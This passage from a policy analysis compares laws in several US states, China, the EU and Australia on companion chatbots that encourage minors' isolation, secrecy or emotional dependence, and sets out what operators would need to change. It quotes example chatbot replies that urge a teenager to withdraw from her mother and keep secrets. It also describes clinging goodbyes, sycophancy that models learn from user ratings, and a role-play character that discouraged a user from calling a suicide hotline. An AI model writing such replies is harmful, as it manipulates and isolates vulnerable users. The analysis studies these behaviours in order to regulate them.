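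New York's law prohibits "unsafe AI companion features", defined as design features that do any of twelve things at any point in a conversation, and does not mention reasonable measures. Taken literally, this means that a single message encouraging a minor to self-isolate breaks the law, however careful the operator was. No known training method guarantees that a language model will never write a particular kind of message. If one reply in a million encouraged isolation, an operator that sent minors ten million replies a day would break the law ten times daily.

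The operator's best defence would be that it had trained the model to avoid such lapses, so a rare one is not a "design feature". The state would answer that the law defines most of these features by what the chatbot writes. A New York court would then face much the same question about design as a court in Washington. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post published two days after the signing, found no ruling or regulation that applied the law to a specific product.

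Connecticut's test is potentially the strictest because, as Tobey and colleagues explain, it depends mainly on what a chatbot "is capable of" rather than on the operator's precautions. Almost any general language model is capable of telling a child to avoid her parents if someone prompts it for long enough. Read literally, the test could keep most companion chatbots away from minors, much as the California bill that Newsom vetoed would have.

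The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" probably softens this, because a court could consider what a chatbot might do in ordinary use rather than what an expert could provoke it to do. But the standard still gives operators in Connecticut a reason not to test for isolating messages, since finding one may prove that the harm was foreseeable, whereas in Colorado such testing helps build a defence. Refusing to test wouldn't be safe either, because a court could decide that a sensible company would have known anyway.

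### How California's SB 1119 changed

Legislators rewrote SB 1119 several times between March and September 2026. The first version stated only that the legislature intended to pass legislation on chatbots and children's safety. CalMatters publishes summaries that show the later changes.

The first substantive version would have required a yearly assessment of risks to children and an independent audit. The attorney general would have published an annual report on the audits. Children who suffered actual harm could have sued for exemplary damages, which are meant to punish the operator. A later draft called these punitive damages.

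Legislators then broadened the bill by adding a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose "an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor" and by letting children sue over any covered harm. But the same draft weakened the bill by dropping the attorney general's annual public report.

A later draft removed the general duty and the punitive damages, and again required children to show actual harm to sue. Auditors would no longer send every report to the attorney general, who could instead request one for cause. Newsom signed the amended bill on 10 September.

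Losing the general duty matters most for isolation. In the final law, covered harms include severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm. Suppose a chatbot never criticises anyone, but a boy talks to it late every night, drifts away from his friends and becomes seriously depressed. Under a general duty with that definition of harm, his parents could have argued that the product posed an unreasonable risk, even if they couldn't point to any forbidden message.

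Without the general duty, the parents would have to rely on the list of forbidden conduct or on the law's more specific requirements, such as its time limits. The operator must also reasonably mitigate any foreseeable risk that its own assessment identifies. This requirement preserves some of the general duty, but how much depends on how thorough the assessment is.

OpenAI supported the bill, but that doesn't establish that it asked for these deletions, and the summaries don't record who did.

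SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's protections for users whom an operator knows to be minors and replaces them with a longer set. SB 243's requirement of a suicide protocol still covers users of all ages.

### Exemptions and who wrote them

New York's legislators seem to have recognized that a ban on isolating messages would have little effect if it exempted the chatbots that teenagers use. According to Bot Mutiny, the signed law covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". It exempts chatbots offered only for a business's internal use. It also exempts those offered only for customer service, or for research and technical help, if they cannot respond on other topics. ChatGPT isn't exempt, because it can discuss other topics, such as a breakup.

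New York now has two laws on AI companions, and their scope is very different. The new law may cover a general assistant that the 2025 law does not. Its operator could then have to protect teenagers from messages that encourage isolation, without having to provide the suicide protocol that the 2025 law requires for any user.

Washington exempts a chatbot used only for business purposes, such as customer service, if it does not sustain a relationship "and" produce outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. Read literally, this exempts a business chatbot that does just one of these things. A stand-alone voice assistant is exempt only if it does not sustain a relationship "or" produce such outputs, so it must do neither. The legislators may not have intended the difference.

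Washington also exempts chatbots limited to video games, and its definition of an operator excludes tools used specifically for education. A tutoring program sold to schools could therefore escape the law. This may be a mistake, because Hwang and colleagues found that users can become attached even to a chatbot with no name or personality. A general assistant that a pupil uses for homework should still be covered.

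California exempts universities that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff. Colorado's draft rules would exempt chatbots confined to a narrow task, such as scheduling an appointment. In applying the exemption for business tools, the department would consider whether any consumer can use the product and whether the company markets it mainly to businesses.

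McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports for NPR that technology companies are trying to shape the rules so that some of their main products fall outside them. A definition based on how a product is designed and marketed would exclude a general assistant without naming it. Such a definition can also have an innocent purpose, since few legislators want to regulate an airline's booking assistant as a companion.

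New York's law had different origins. Kristen Gonzalez, the senator who introduced it, worked closely with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, praised the bill because the industry it regulates had not written it.

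Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Assembly passed the bill unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups. This history may help explain why the bill has narrow exemptions and no defence of reasonable measures. It may also explain why the bill as introduced forbade chatbots to refer to themselves as "I" or "me" with minors. That provision seems to have been dropped from the final list.

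### The other states, and adults

Oregon, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also give minors extra protection. Tobey and colleagues found that these protections generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency, though the details vary. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, like Colorado and Connecticut, cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, while most of the other states cover only chatbots that sustain a relationship. Of the twelve states, only Hawaii has no exception for business chatbots.

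Most of these laws apply the extra protections only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Adults get much less protection. For example, Washington would require an operator to tell them that the chatbot is not human and to have a protocol for suicidal users, but its ban on listed manipulative techniques would cover them only if the chatbot was directed to minors.

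The People First bill, a model text for state legislatures, would protect adults as well as minors. This fits the evidence better in one respect, because a widower with nobody else to talk to may be more vulnerable than a teenager who sees friends at school every weekday. But legislatures couldn't extend the existing laws to adults just by deleting the word "minor", because several of those laws restrict romantic conversation, which many adults seek from a companion chatbot.

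Secrecy is also different for adults. A chatbot is nearly always wrong to tell a twelve-year-old to hide their conversations from her parents, but the same advice may protect a woman whose husband reads her messages and threatens her.

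## How do China, the European Union and Australia handle the same conduct?

Unlike most American states, China protects adults as well as minors from chatbots that damage their relationships. Its rules, in force since July 2026, forbid operators to make replacing social contact a goal of their service. The European Union has no rule as specific, though its ban on manipulative AI could cover the worst cases. Australia mainly tries to keep harmful content away from children.

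### What China's rules cover

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), published draft rules for comment on 27 December 2025. On 10 April 2026, it and four other government bodies issued the final rules, which took effect on 15 July. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, saw the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, which had previously focused on controlling content.

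China's rules apply to services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

The rules don't define "continuing", so operators have had to decide for themselves which products the rules cover. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that the country's leading AI companies all removed user-created characters and kept their general assistants. Two of those assistants, Doubao and Qwen, had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March. A general assistant that slowly becomes someone's confidant may still fall under the rules, but nobody yet knows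 at what point.

### The ban on replacing other people

Article 10 forbids operators to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. The draft had "design goal" instead of "goal". The new wording seems wider, because it could also cover a company that designs a harmless product and a year later sets its staff a target for how many hours people spend on it each night. Under either wording, the regulator has to establish a purpose. If a chatbot learned from users' ratings to side with children against their parents, and nobody at the company wanted that, the company would not have broken this article.

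Article 8 deals with excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships, regardless of purpose. Translators disagree about whether an operator must do all of these things to break the rule. Latham & Watkins joins them with "and", while an English version on a Chinese government website, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), uses "or". The Chinese text has only a comma before the part about relationships.

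The narrower reading, in which the flattery or dependence must damage the user's relationships, is probably right. The next item in Article 8 has the same structure. It forbids manipulating users into unreasonable decisions and adds, after a comma, "damaging" their lawful interests. That damage is plainly a result of the decisions. A complete Japanese translation by a law firm, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also treats the damage to relationships as part of a single offence. But on this reading the regulator has to show that a chatbot damaged someone's relationships, which has been hard to do even with year-long surveys.

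Article 8 also differs from most American provisions in what it regulates. Its first four items forbid generating certain content, such as encouragement of suicide, but the item on relationships covers what the service does to the user. An operator could violate that item through months of flattery, even if no single message would be unlawful in New York. The reply to the fifteen-year-old who wanted to talk to her mother would be evidence of a violation, but probably not a violation by itself. The rules have no provision on secrecy, so the regulator might have to rely on a vaguer item about content that could harm minors' mental health.

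A Chinese survey gives some support to the concern about relationships. In the 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). As with the American surveys, this doesn't establish that AI caused the preference.

### Dependence, long sessions and goodbyes

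The regulator changed many of the draft's provisions on dependence before it issued the final rules.

| Subject | Draft | Final rules | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting dependence | Operators must assess users' emotions and how dependent they are | Operators must be able to warn of excessive dependence | Everyone |
| Responding to dependence | Intervene if a user is addicted, and display a notice that the content is AI-generated | Display the notice | Everyone |
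| Two hours of continuous use | Prompt the user to pause | Remind the user to watch the time, every two hours | Everyone |
| Leaving | Companionship services may not obstruct users who want to leave | No covered service may obstruct them, including by continuing the conversation | Everyone |
| Virtual partners and relatives | Guardians must consent to emotional companionship for minors; no imitating an elderly user's relatives | Banned for minors; the rule on elderly users is gone | Minors |

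The final rules are weaker on dependence. They still require operators to identify "safety risks" to users, but no longer require them to assess how dependent each user is. This may be because assessing dependence means analysing people's private conversations. Xin Yanyan, an AI governance researcher interviewed in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), considers it an open question how far operators should intervene to protect users without overriding their autonomy.

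When an operator finds signs of dependence, the only specific response the rules require is a reminder that the user is talking to a machine. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, expect people who know this to be much less likely to become dependent, but they cite no evidence. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) point to research suggesting that users typically know they are not talking to a real person and become emotionally involved anyway. If so, the reminder would tell most dependent users something they already know.

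Operators must do more in an emergency. If a user is in extreme distress, the chatbot has to respond with calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If the user's life is in danger, the operator must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A user who has stopped seeing his friends but shows no distress would get only the notice.

The two-hour reminder applies to every user. Latham & Watkins' summary ties it to users who show signs of dependence, but City-Yuwa Partners' translation lists it as a separate requirement without that condition. The reminder is a poor test of isolation, because someone who talks to a companion for ninety minutes every evening would never see it, while someone who uses one once on a long train journey would.

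The rule on leaving targets this conduct more directly. An operator must offer an easy way out, such as a button or a keyword, and stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave. Taken literally, this forbids all the replies De Freitas and colleagues recorded that try to keep users from leaving, even the hint about "one more thing". The rule also protects adults.

Minors get the strictest protection. Besides the ban on virtual partners and relatives, operators need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under fourteen. They must also provide a mode for minors with time limits and regular reminders of reality, and let guardians block particular characters. For elderly users, operators' main duties are to give guidance and display warnings. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for relying on a single criterion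 to identify vulnerable people and propose considering mental state as well. The evidence on who is most at risk supports their position.

### How well China's rules work so far

Operators must send the regulator a safety assessment when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for the assessment before they list an app. These checks could catch a badly designed companion earlier than American states do, since those states mostly act after someone complains or sues.

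But Just Security points out that the assessment has no category for emotional dependence. The draft would have required operators to report how they had carried out most of their duties, including the duty to assess dependence. The final list instead covers crises, hours of use and users' ages, so an operator could complete the assessment without checking whether its chatbot turns people against their friends.

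China's fines are low. The maximum under the rules themselves is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only if the violation harms someone's life or health. New York's 2025 law allows about $15,000 for each day of violations. The Chinese regulator's power to suspend a service is probably a much greater threat to a large company.

Early compliance was uneven. When 北京日报 tested companion apps as the rules took effect (*AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧*, 2026), some required new users to prove their identity, but three well-known ones let them start without doing so. On one of these apps, Maoxiang, a reporter who told a character that they were thirteen got a warning about minors. Another user was able to close the warning and continue.

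Another app, Zhumengdao, limited minors to forty minutes a day and reminded them to rest every fifteen minutes. A reporter can check time limits like these much more easily than whether a companion encourages a child to avoid her classmates. Yao Rong, an education professor interviewed in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), warns that pop-ups and a mode for minors don't prove that a company has met its duty. In Yao's view, it also matters whether the product's design keeps users talking and deepens their dependence.

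### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

Fraser and colleagues report that European law treated companion chatbots as a low-risk use of AI, subject only to basic transparency duties. Article 50 of the AI Act requires operators to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. But Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain kinds of manipulation by any AI system, including chatbots. The ban would cover a message that encourages a user's isolation only if the message met every element of the definition of banned manipulation.

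**Technique.** The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Telling a girl that her mother will only take the friend's side could be deceptive, because the chatbot has no way of knowing that. "Purposefully" raises the same problem as "designed to" in Washington's law. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can be manipulative without anyone intending it, for example because it learned manipulation from its training data or from human feedback, but the guidelines don't bind courts.

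**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must aim to distort the person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. This requirement is plausibly met if the girl had planned to tell her mother and the chatbot talked her out of it. It would be hard to prove in most cases, because teenagers often choose on their own not to tell their parents things. The sycophancy experiments don't help much, because an average effect can't show that a reply changed any particular person's mind.

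The decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, though the operator need not have intended the harm. A suicide would qualify, and severe depression after a year of withdrawal might, because the Act's preamble recognises harm that accumulates over time. Keeping one quarrel secret would not qualify, and losing touch with two friends may not unless it also damages the person's health. This requirement would exclude most messages that encourage isolation and most clinging farewells.

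Article 5 also bans exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, so it suits cases involving children better, and it could also protect an elderly widower. It is uncertain whether loneliness counts as a "social situation". The ban still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

An operator that breaks Article 5 of the EU's AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is therefore a serious threat in a case like Adam Raine's, if the allegations were proved, but it is of little use against everyday encouragement to stay in and chat.

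Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million, as 段 and colleagues note. This is Europe's best-known penalty against a companion app, but it was for breaking privacy law, not for encouraging users' isolation.

段 and colleagues report that members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk, which would bring stricter duties. In November 2025, the Parliament also passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of sixteen to use them without parental consent.

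The Commission's plan for a Digital Fairness Act could matter more for isolation. In 2025 the Commission consulted the public on using the Act to tackle addictive design and manipulative interfaces. A ban on such designs could cover chatbots that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, without requiring proof of significant harm. It might not cover a chatbot that lets users leave freely but tells them that their friends don't deserve them.

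### Australia's online safety code

Australia regulates companion chatbots through an industry code under its Online Safety Act. A national regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces the code. Operators must assess the risk that their chatbots will produce harmful material, such as pornography or encouragement of self-harm, and must keep children away from that material, in some cases by checking users' ages.

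Fraser and colleagues rate the code as strong on restricting access and content and very strong on holding operators accountable, but they conclude that it needs more measures against harmful relationships between chatbots and users. The reply to the fifteen-year-old contains none of the material the code mainly covers, so an operator could comply with the code and still let its chatbot send that reply.

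They found the opposite pattern in OpenAI's own safety policies, which they call world-leading on unhealthy relationships with chatbots but weak on accountability. OpenAI's promises therefore come closer than Australia's code to a duty not to isolate users, though the company can change them at any time.

The researchers favour a general duty of care, which would require operators to protect users even from harms that aren't on any list. Like the general duty that California's legislators dropped from SB 1119, it could cover isolation even when the chatbot sends no forbidden message, but operators would find it harder to know in advance what it required.

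### Where the American wording does better and worse

The following cases include conduct that the Chinese and European rules can cover but the American ones don't, and vice versa. Australia's code probably wouldn't cover any of them.

| Case | American state laws | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion tells a girl to keep their conversation from her mother | Yes in New York and Washington | Unclear if it happens once | Only if significant harm is likely |
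| A companion pleads with an adult who says goodbye | Generally no | Yes | Probably not |
| A widower stops seeing his brother after a year with a companion that flatters him but never criticises anyone | Generally no | Yes, if the regulator can show that the flattery caused it | Only if the companion manipulated him or exploited his age, and he suffered significant harm |
| A homework assistant tells a boy to avoid his father, in their only conversation | Probably in New York; less clear in Washington | Probably not, without continuing emotional interaction | Only if significant harm is likely |

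China's rules and the EU's ban protect users from manipulation whether or not the operator knows their age. This is an advantage even when the user is a minor, because many American laws make that protection depend on the operator knowing the user's age, so an operator can argue that it thought a fifteen-year-old was an adult.

Australia's advantage is supervision. Its code already makes operators answer to a specialist regulator for the risks they identify, so adding isolation would be fairly simple. Washington State bans isolating messages but may not learn about one until a parent finds it on a child's phone.

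The American state laws are much better suited to dealing with a single message. New York's attorney general would need little more than a transcript of a chatbot telling a child to keep their conversations secret. A Chinese official would probably have to find out what happened to the child's relationships, and a European official would have to show that serious harm was at least likely. The state laws also give operators a clearer idea of what to train their models not to write.

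## What would an operator have to change?

To comply with these laws, an operator would have to train its model to avoid certain sentences, find out which users are children, and change what the chatbot remembers about them. Most of this is ordinary engineering. It is harder to decide what the chatbot should say to an unhappy teenager, since a kind reply can still make her slightly less likely to talk to anyone else.

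### Finding out who is a minor

An operator that doesn't know a user is fifteen will give her the adult version, so most of the protections won't apply to her. Under the California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that chooses to determine ages must rely mainly on an age bracket sent by the phone's operating system or app store. If the operator instead gives everyone the child's version, an adult keeps the child's time limits until the operator actually knows he is an adult.

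Under New York's law, an operator may accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, operators must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous. Washington's law doesn't require age checks. Its protections for minors mostly depend on the operator knowing the user's age, which gives operators a reason not to ask.

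OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version for teenagers that the company launched in August 2026. Users get this version automatically if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. When the system isn't confident, OpenAI's policy is to assume that the user is a minor and let adults prove otherwise, for example with a selfie check, according to AiNews.

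It is unclear how many teenagers the system misses. Torney and Radesky ask in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well it detects those who give a false age or don't log in. Those who don't log in are probably harder to detect, because the system has little more than one conversation to judge from.

### The behaviour policy and the training

A behaviour policy describes in writing how the model should respond, and it guides the people who train and test the model. California requires any operator that lets children use its chatbot to publish a child safety policy describing how it designed the chatbot to prevent harm. The operator can publish a general version but needs a specific one internally, because an instruction to "support healthy relationships" wouldn't help a reviewer choose between two sympathetic replies.

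OpenAI added principles for under-18s to its policy in December 2025. According to *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT should encourage offline relationships and take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. The principle on secrets is narrower than Washington's wording, which covers encouraging a minor to withhold any information from parents, even about a quarrel with a best friend.

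Under the August 2026 update, which went further, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers, use romantic language with them, or imply that it has feelings. It also shouldn't call itself a friend, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had looked for cues in the model's replies that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it. These rules closely match the items on claimed emotions and relationships in New York's and California's lists.

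A policy has no effect until the operator trains the model to follow it. The main risk comes from ratings, since people tend to prefer replies that take their side. An operator could collect thousands of messages in which teenagers complain about friends and relatives, and have the model write several replies to each. Reviewers would give higher ratings to replies that acknowledge the feeling without endorsing withdrawal, and training would make such replies more common. The reviewers would have to follow the policy rather than their own taste, or they might reward the same agreement that caused the problem.

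The examples should include long conversations, since a model that answers a first complaint well may answer the fortieth differently. They should also include cases where a child is right to keep her distance from someone, or the model could learn to tell every child to go back to her parents.

The three states require different amounts of this training. New York's text covers any flattery or sycophancy towards a minor. California's covers only excessive praise or flattery, and Washington's covers only excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". A model that never praised a child excessively but always agreed with her complaints might satisfy California and Washington on this point, but not New York.

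### Personas and checks on output

The same model can behave very differently depending on its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives it before each conversation. A system prompt might tell it to be Luna, a devoted girlfriend who hates being left alone. An operator would have to remove such instructions for minors, because all three states' lists cover simulated romance. New York's list also covers any suggestion that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. LaCasse reports that when Governor Hochul signed New York's law, she said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends.

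Users can also ask for a persona, so the model needs a rule for whose instructions take priority. OpenAI gives each instruction a level of authority and tells its models to follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. A higher-level rule against encouraging dependence can then override both a developer's Luna persona and a teenager's request that the chatbot play a jealous boyfriend.

Torney and Radesky, who write for Common Sense Media, found that teenagers can make ChatGPT warmer and more enthusiastic, which they think may conflict with the aim of reducing emotional dependence. The steering-vector trial partly supports this concern, since a teenager who made a typical model slightly warmer could be moving it towards the level at which attachment peaked. An operator could let minors choose colours and voices but not change the model's warmth.

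Even a well-trained model will sometimes write a reply that encourages isolation. An operator can add a classifier that checks each draft before the user sees it and has the model write another if the draft seems to encourage isolation. The three laws don't mention such a check, but it is especially useful in New York, where a single message may be unlawful. Chatbots usually display a reply while they are still writing it, so the operator would have to delay the text slightly or withdraw it partway through.

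The operator would have to give the classifier the conversation as well as the draft reply. "Let's keep this between us" is harmless if a boy is planning his mother's birthday party, but not if he has just said that he is afraid to tell her something. A check on individual replies would also miss a chatbot that agrees a little too readily every night for months. To catch that, the operator would have to review whole conversations.

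### Memory

California's law requires operators to turn memory off by default, which should make it harder for a chatbot to claim to know a child best. This requirement and the law's other limits apply from 1 July 2027.

| Default setting in California | Under 16 | Aged 16 or 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Using earlier conversations in later ones | Off | Off, unless the operator has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures |
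| Continuing a saved conversation | Apparently off, because the exception covers only older children | Allowed, if the operator doesn't use saved conversations to build a lasting profile |
| Push notifications | Off | Off |
| Longest continuous session | One hour | One hour |
| Total time per day | Two hours across the operator's companion chatbots | Two hours across the operator's companion chatbots |

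Only a parent can change these settings, and only through an account linked to the child's. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. Parents must also be able to block access entirely for a child under sixteen.

For older teenagers, an operator can control memory by stopping the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations on topics the operator has identified as especially risky for children. Or it can use technical controls supported by research, such as limits on the length of conversations. An operator that classed family conflict as risky could let the chatbot remember a seventeen-year-old's chemistry syllabus but not his complaint about his father.

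New York's rule is stricter in one respect because, besides setting the twelve-hour limit, the New York State Senate's text bars the use of personal matters learned "in any previous user session". If a boy mentions a quarrel in one session and opens a new one a few hours later, the chatbot can't use what he said. Parents can't turn this ban off.

The rule also seems to cover information that could protect a child. California allows a chatbot to remember whatever is necessary for the child's safety, but New York's text has no such exception. If a girl said on Monday that she had thought about killing herself, the chatbot apparently couldn't take this into account when she asked on Tuesday how many painkillers were in a packet. The attorney general has the power to make rules under the law and should use it to clarify this.

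Limits on memory also keep a chatbot from following up when it encourages a user to talk to other people. If it helps a girl plan a conversation with her mother, for example, it can't ask her the next day how it went. Judging by the steering-vector trial, the limits may also do little to reduce attachment.

### Notifications, goodbyes and time limits

A notification can reach a child while she is at dinner with her family. "I've been thinking about you" is particularly hard to ignore because it seems to come from someone waiting for an answer. California's default turns off all push notifications, including harmless ones about homework. Washington's list covers reminders for minors to return for emotional support or companionship, so an operator there could still send the homework reminder. In New York, a message asking how she feels today would probably count as an unprompted question about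 emotions.

How a chatbot handles goodbyes is among the easiest things to change. It has to recognise that a user wants to leave, reply briefly, and add nothing that invites an answer. The Washington State Legislature's text addresses the crudest alternative, simulated distress or guilt when a minor tries to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account. A message such as "I want to say one more thing" expresses no distress, but it may still fall under the separate items in Washington and California on discouraging breaks. New York's list covers "emotional appeals", which would include pleading but probably not hinting at a secret.

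California's time limits address the displacement of time with other people. The default daily limit of two hours would have roughly halved the time Adam Raine was spending on ChatGPT in March 2025. But the limit counts only one operator's chatbots, so a child could use a second company's app for another two hours. The law also doesn't define how long a break must be before a new session begins. If five minutes were enough, the one-hour session limit would do little more than remind a child to take a short break.

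At launch, ChatGPT for Teens fell short of these defaults. It suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Teenagers or their parents can also set Quiet Hours, when the chatbot is unavailable, and parents can switch off memory. Families have to choose most of these protections themselves, whereas California requires the restrictive setting unless a parent relaxes it. This matters because most families don't use parental controls, as Torney and Radesky point out.

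Washington doesn't limit time at all. It requires a reminder every hour that the chatbot isn't human, while California requires such reminders "periodically".

An operator also has to decide what happens when a child's hour runs out in the middle of a serious conversation. California's law makes no exception to its time limits when a child is in distress. The operator should at least warn the child a few minutes beforehand, and leave a way to reach a crisis line on the screen after the chat closes.

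### Referral to people

The laws don't require operators to refer users to other people except in emergencies. In California, an operator must give a child who expresses suicidal thoughts a clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator decides the threat is credible and imminent, it must also either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Washington requires crisis referrals too, and makes operators publish how many they issued in the previous year.

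The three laws require much less for a lonely child who isn't suicidal than for one who is. None of them requires the chatbot to suggest that she talk to a friend. They only restrict discouraging her from doing so. An operator that wanted to reduce isolation would have to go beyond the law, as OpenAI's commitment to encouraging offline relationships does on paper.

The Raine case suggests that the number of referrals is a poor measure of whether a chatbot is helping users turn to other people. A useful referral names a particular person and helps the user decide how to start the conversation. For example, a chatbot could ask a boy which teacher he gets on with, then help him write a two-line email asking to talk after class.

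### Five replies to a fifteen-year-old

Suppose a fifteen-year-old writes, "My mum never listens. You're the only one who understands me." The table shows whether each of five possible replies contains something on the states' lists. In Washington and California, a "yes" does not by itself mean the operator broke the law.

| Reply | Washington | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Encouraging withdrawal:** "Then stop trying with her. You've got me, and she doesn't need to know what we talk about." | Yes: it promotes isolation and encourages withholding information from a parent | Yes: it encourages self-isolation and secrecy | Yes: it encourages reliance on the chatbot for emotional support |
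| **Claiming a special bond:** "I do understand you, maybe better than anyone. I'll always be here." | Perhaps, as promoting exclusive reliance | Yes: it implies a personal relationship | Yes: it claims a special understanding of the child |
| **Warm agreement:** "That must hurt so much. You deserve someone who listens, and she clearly doesn't." | Perhaps, if a court finds that it is "designed to" promote isolation from family | Probably, as sycophancy | Probably not |
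| **Acknowledging and asking:** "That sounds lonely. What happened the last time you tried to tell her something?" | No | Probably not, since the child raised the subject | No |
| **Helping her talk to someone:** "That sounds lonely. I've only heard a little of this, so I can't know what your mum would say. Do you want to work out the one thing you'd most like her to hear? Or is there someone else you'd rather tell first?" | No | Probably not | No |

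The warm agreement needs the most attention. A tired teenager would probably rate it highest, and an operator that trained its model only on California's list could leave it in place, because it doesn't tell her to avoid her mother or claim to be her friend. But the chatbot confirms that the mother doesn't listen after hearing only one sentence about her, which gives the daughter less reason to try talking to her again.

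The two best replies acknowledge that she is lonely without agreeing with her about her mother. They also don't accept the compliment about being the only one who understands her, though neither rejects it coldly. A reply that began by saying the chatbot was only a language model would be accurate, but she might well take it as another person not listening.

The question should usually come first. "Never listens" could mean that her mother looks at her phone during dinner, or that the girl told her about an assault and her mother didn't believe her. A chatbot that immediately helped her plan another talk would give good advice in the first case and possibly harmful advice in the second.

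New York's law makes the follow-up harder because it covers unprompted content about a user's emotions that goes beyond a direct response. Asking the girl what happened is probably safe, but asking whether she still felt lonely might not be if she had changed the subject to her homework. A cautious operator could train the chatbot to drop the subject whenever the child does, even when a good teacher would gently return to it.

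### When the family is the danger

Suppose the same girl answers that her stepfather hits her when her mother is at work. The chatbot may now be right to advise her to keep away from him and not to tell him that she is looking for help. A model trained never to encourage distance from a relative would not give her this advice, even though she may need it.

California's clause on information about abuse lets the chatbot explain that hitting a child is abuse and tell her how to reach a child protection helpline or a school counsellor. It less clearly covers advice to hide the app from her stepfather, because that may be an instruction to conceal usage and not just information. Explaining that he might be able to see the conversation on her phone would be safer and would give her most of what she needs.

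New York's ban on encouraging secrecy about conversations with the chatbot has no exception for danger. Taken literally, it would make it unlawful for a chatbot to tell a woman not to let a man see their conversation, even if he would hit her for it.

The chatbot can't verify her account and doesn't need to. It can ask whether she is safe now, tell her how to get emergency help if she isn't, and help her think of an adult who could step in, such as an aunt or a teacher. A workable training rule would be that whenever the chatbot supports distance from one person, it also helps the child reach another. Staying at her aunt's house, for example, would take her away from her stepfather without isolating her.

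This rule also helps in less extreme cases. A boy may have good reason to think his parents would throw him out if they learned he was gay. The chatbot shouldn't press him to tell them, and it needn't urge him to keep the secret either. It could say that he can choose when to tell them, and ask whether there is anyone he already trusts enough to tell.

Parental controls and alerts need the same care, because the parent with the linked account may be the abuser. When a child seems likely to harm herself, California allows an alert to a parent only if it wouldn't put her at risk of serious harm. But another section requires operators to notify a parent, "if practicable", once they know from a child's conversations that she has seriously harmed herself. That section doesn't include the exception, so an operator that wanted to avoid notifying a violent stepfather would have to argue that notice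 isn't practicable. The legislature could fix this by adding the exception there.

### Fiction and role-play

Fiction raises a different difficulty, because characters say things that their author doesn't recommend. A tavern keeper in a fantasy game can warn a player to trust nobody in the village without isolating her from anyone. If the same character asks her to skip a real friend's party and keep playing, the request is isolating even though the character is fictional. The best test for an operator is probably whether doing what the character asks would require the player to change something in her own life.

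This test would have caught "Angel to Dead", a character that Futurism's reporters found on Character.AI soon after Megan Garcia sued. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that when a tester said they wanted help from humans, the character acted offended and discouraged them from contacting a real suicide hotline. Once a user mentions real help, the chatbot should leave the story and answer plainly.

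An operator would have to talk to the characters as well as read their descriptions to find out how they behave. Several of the suicide-themed characters on the site had profiles that advertised skill in suicide prevention, but they drew users into role-plays that romanticised suicide.

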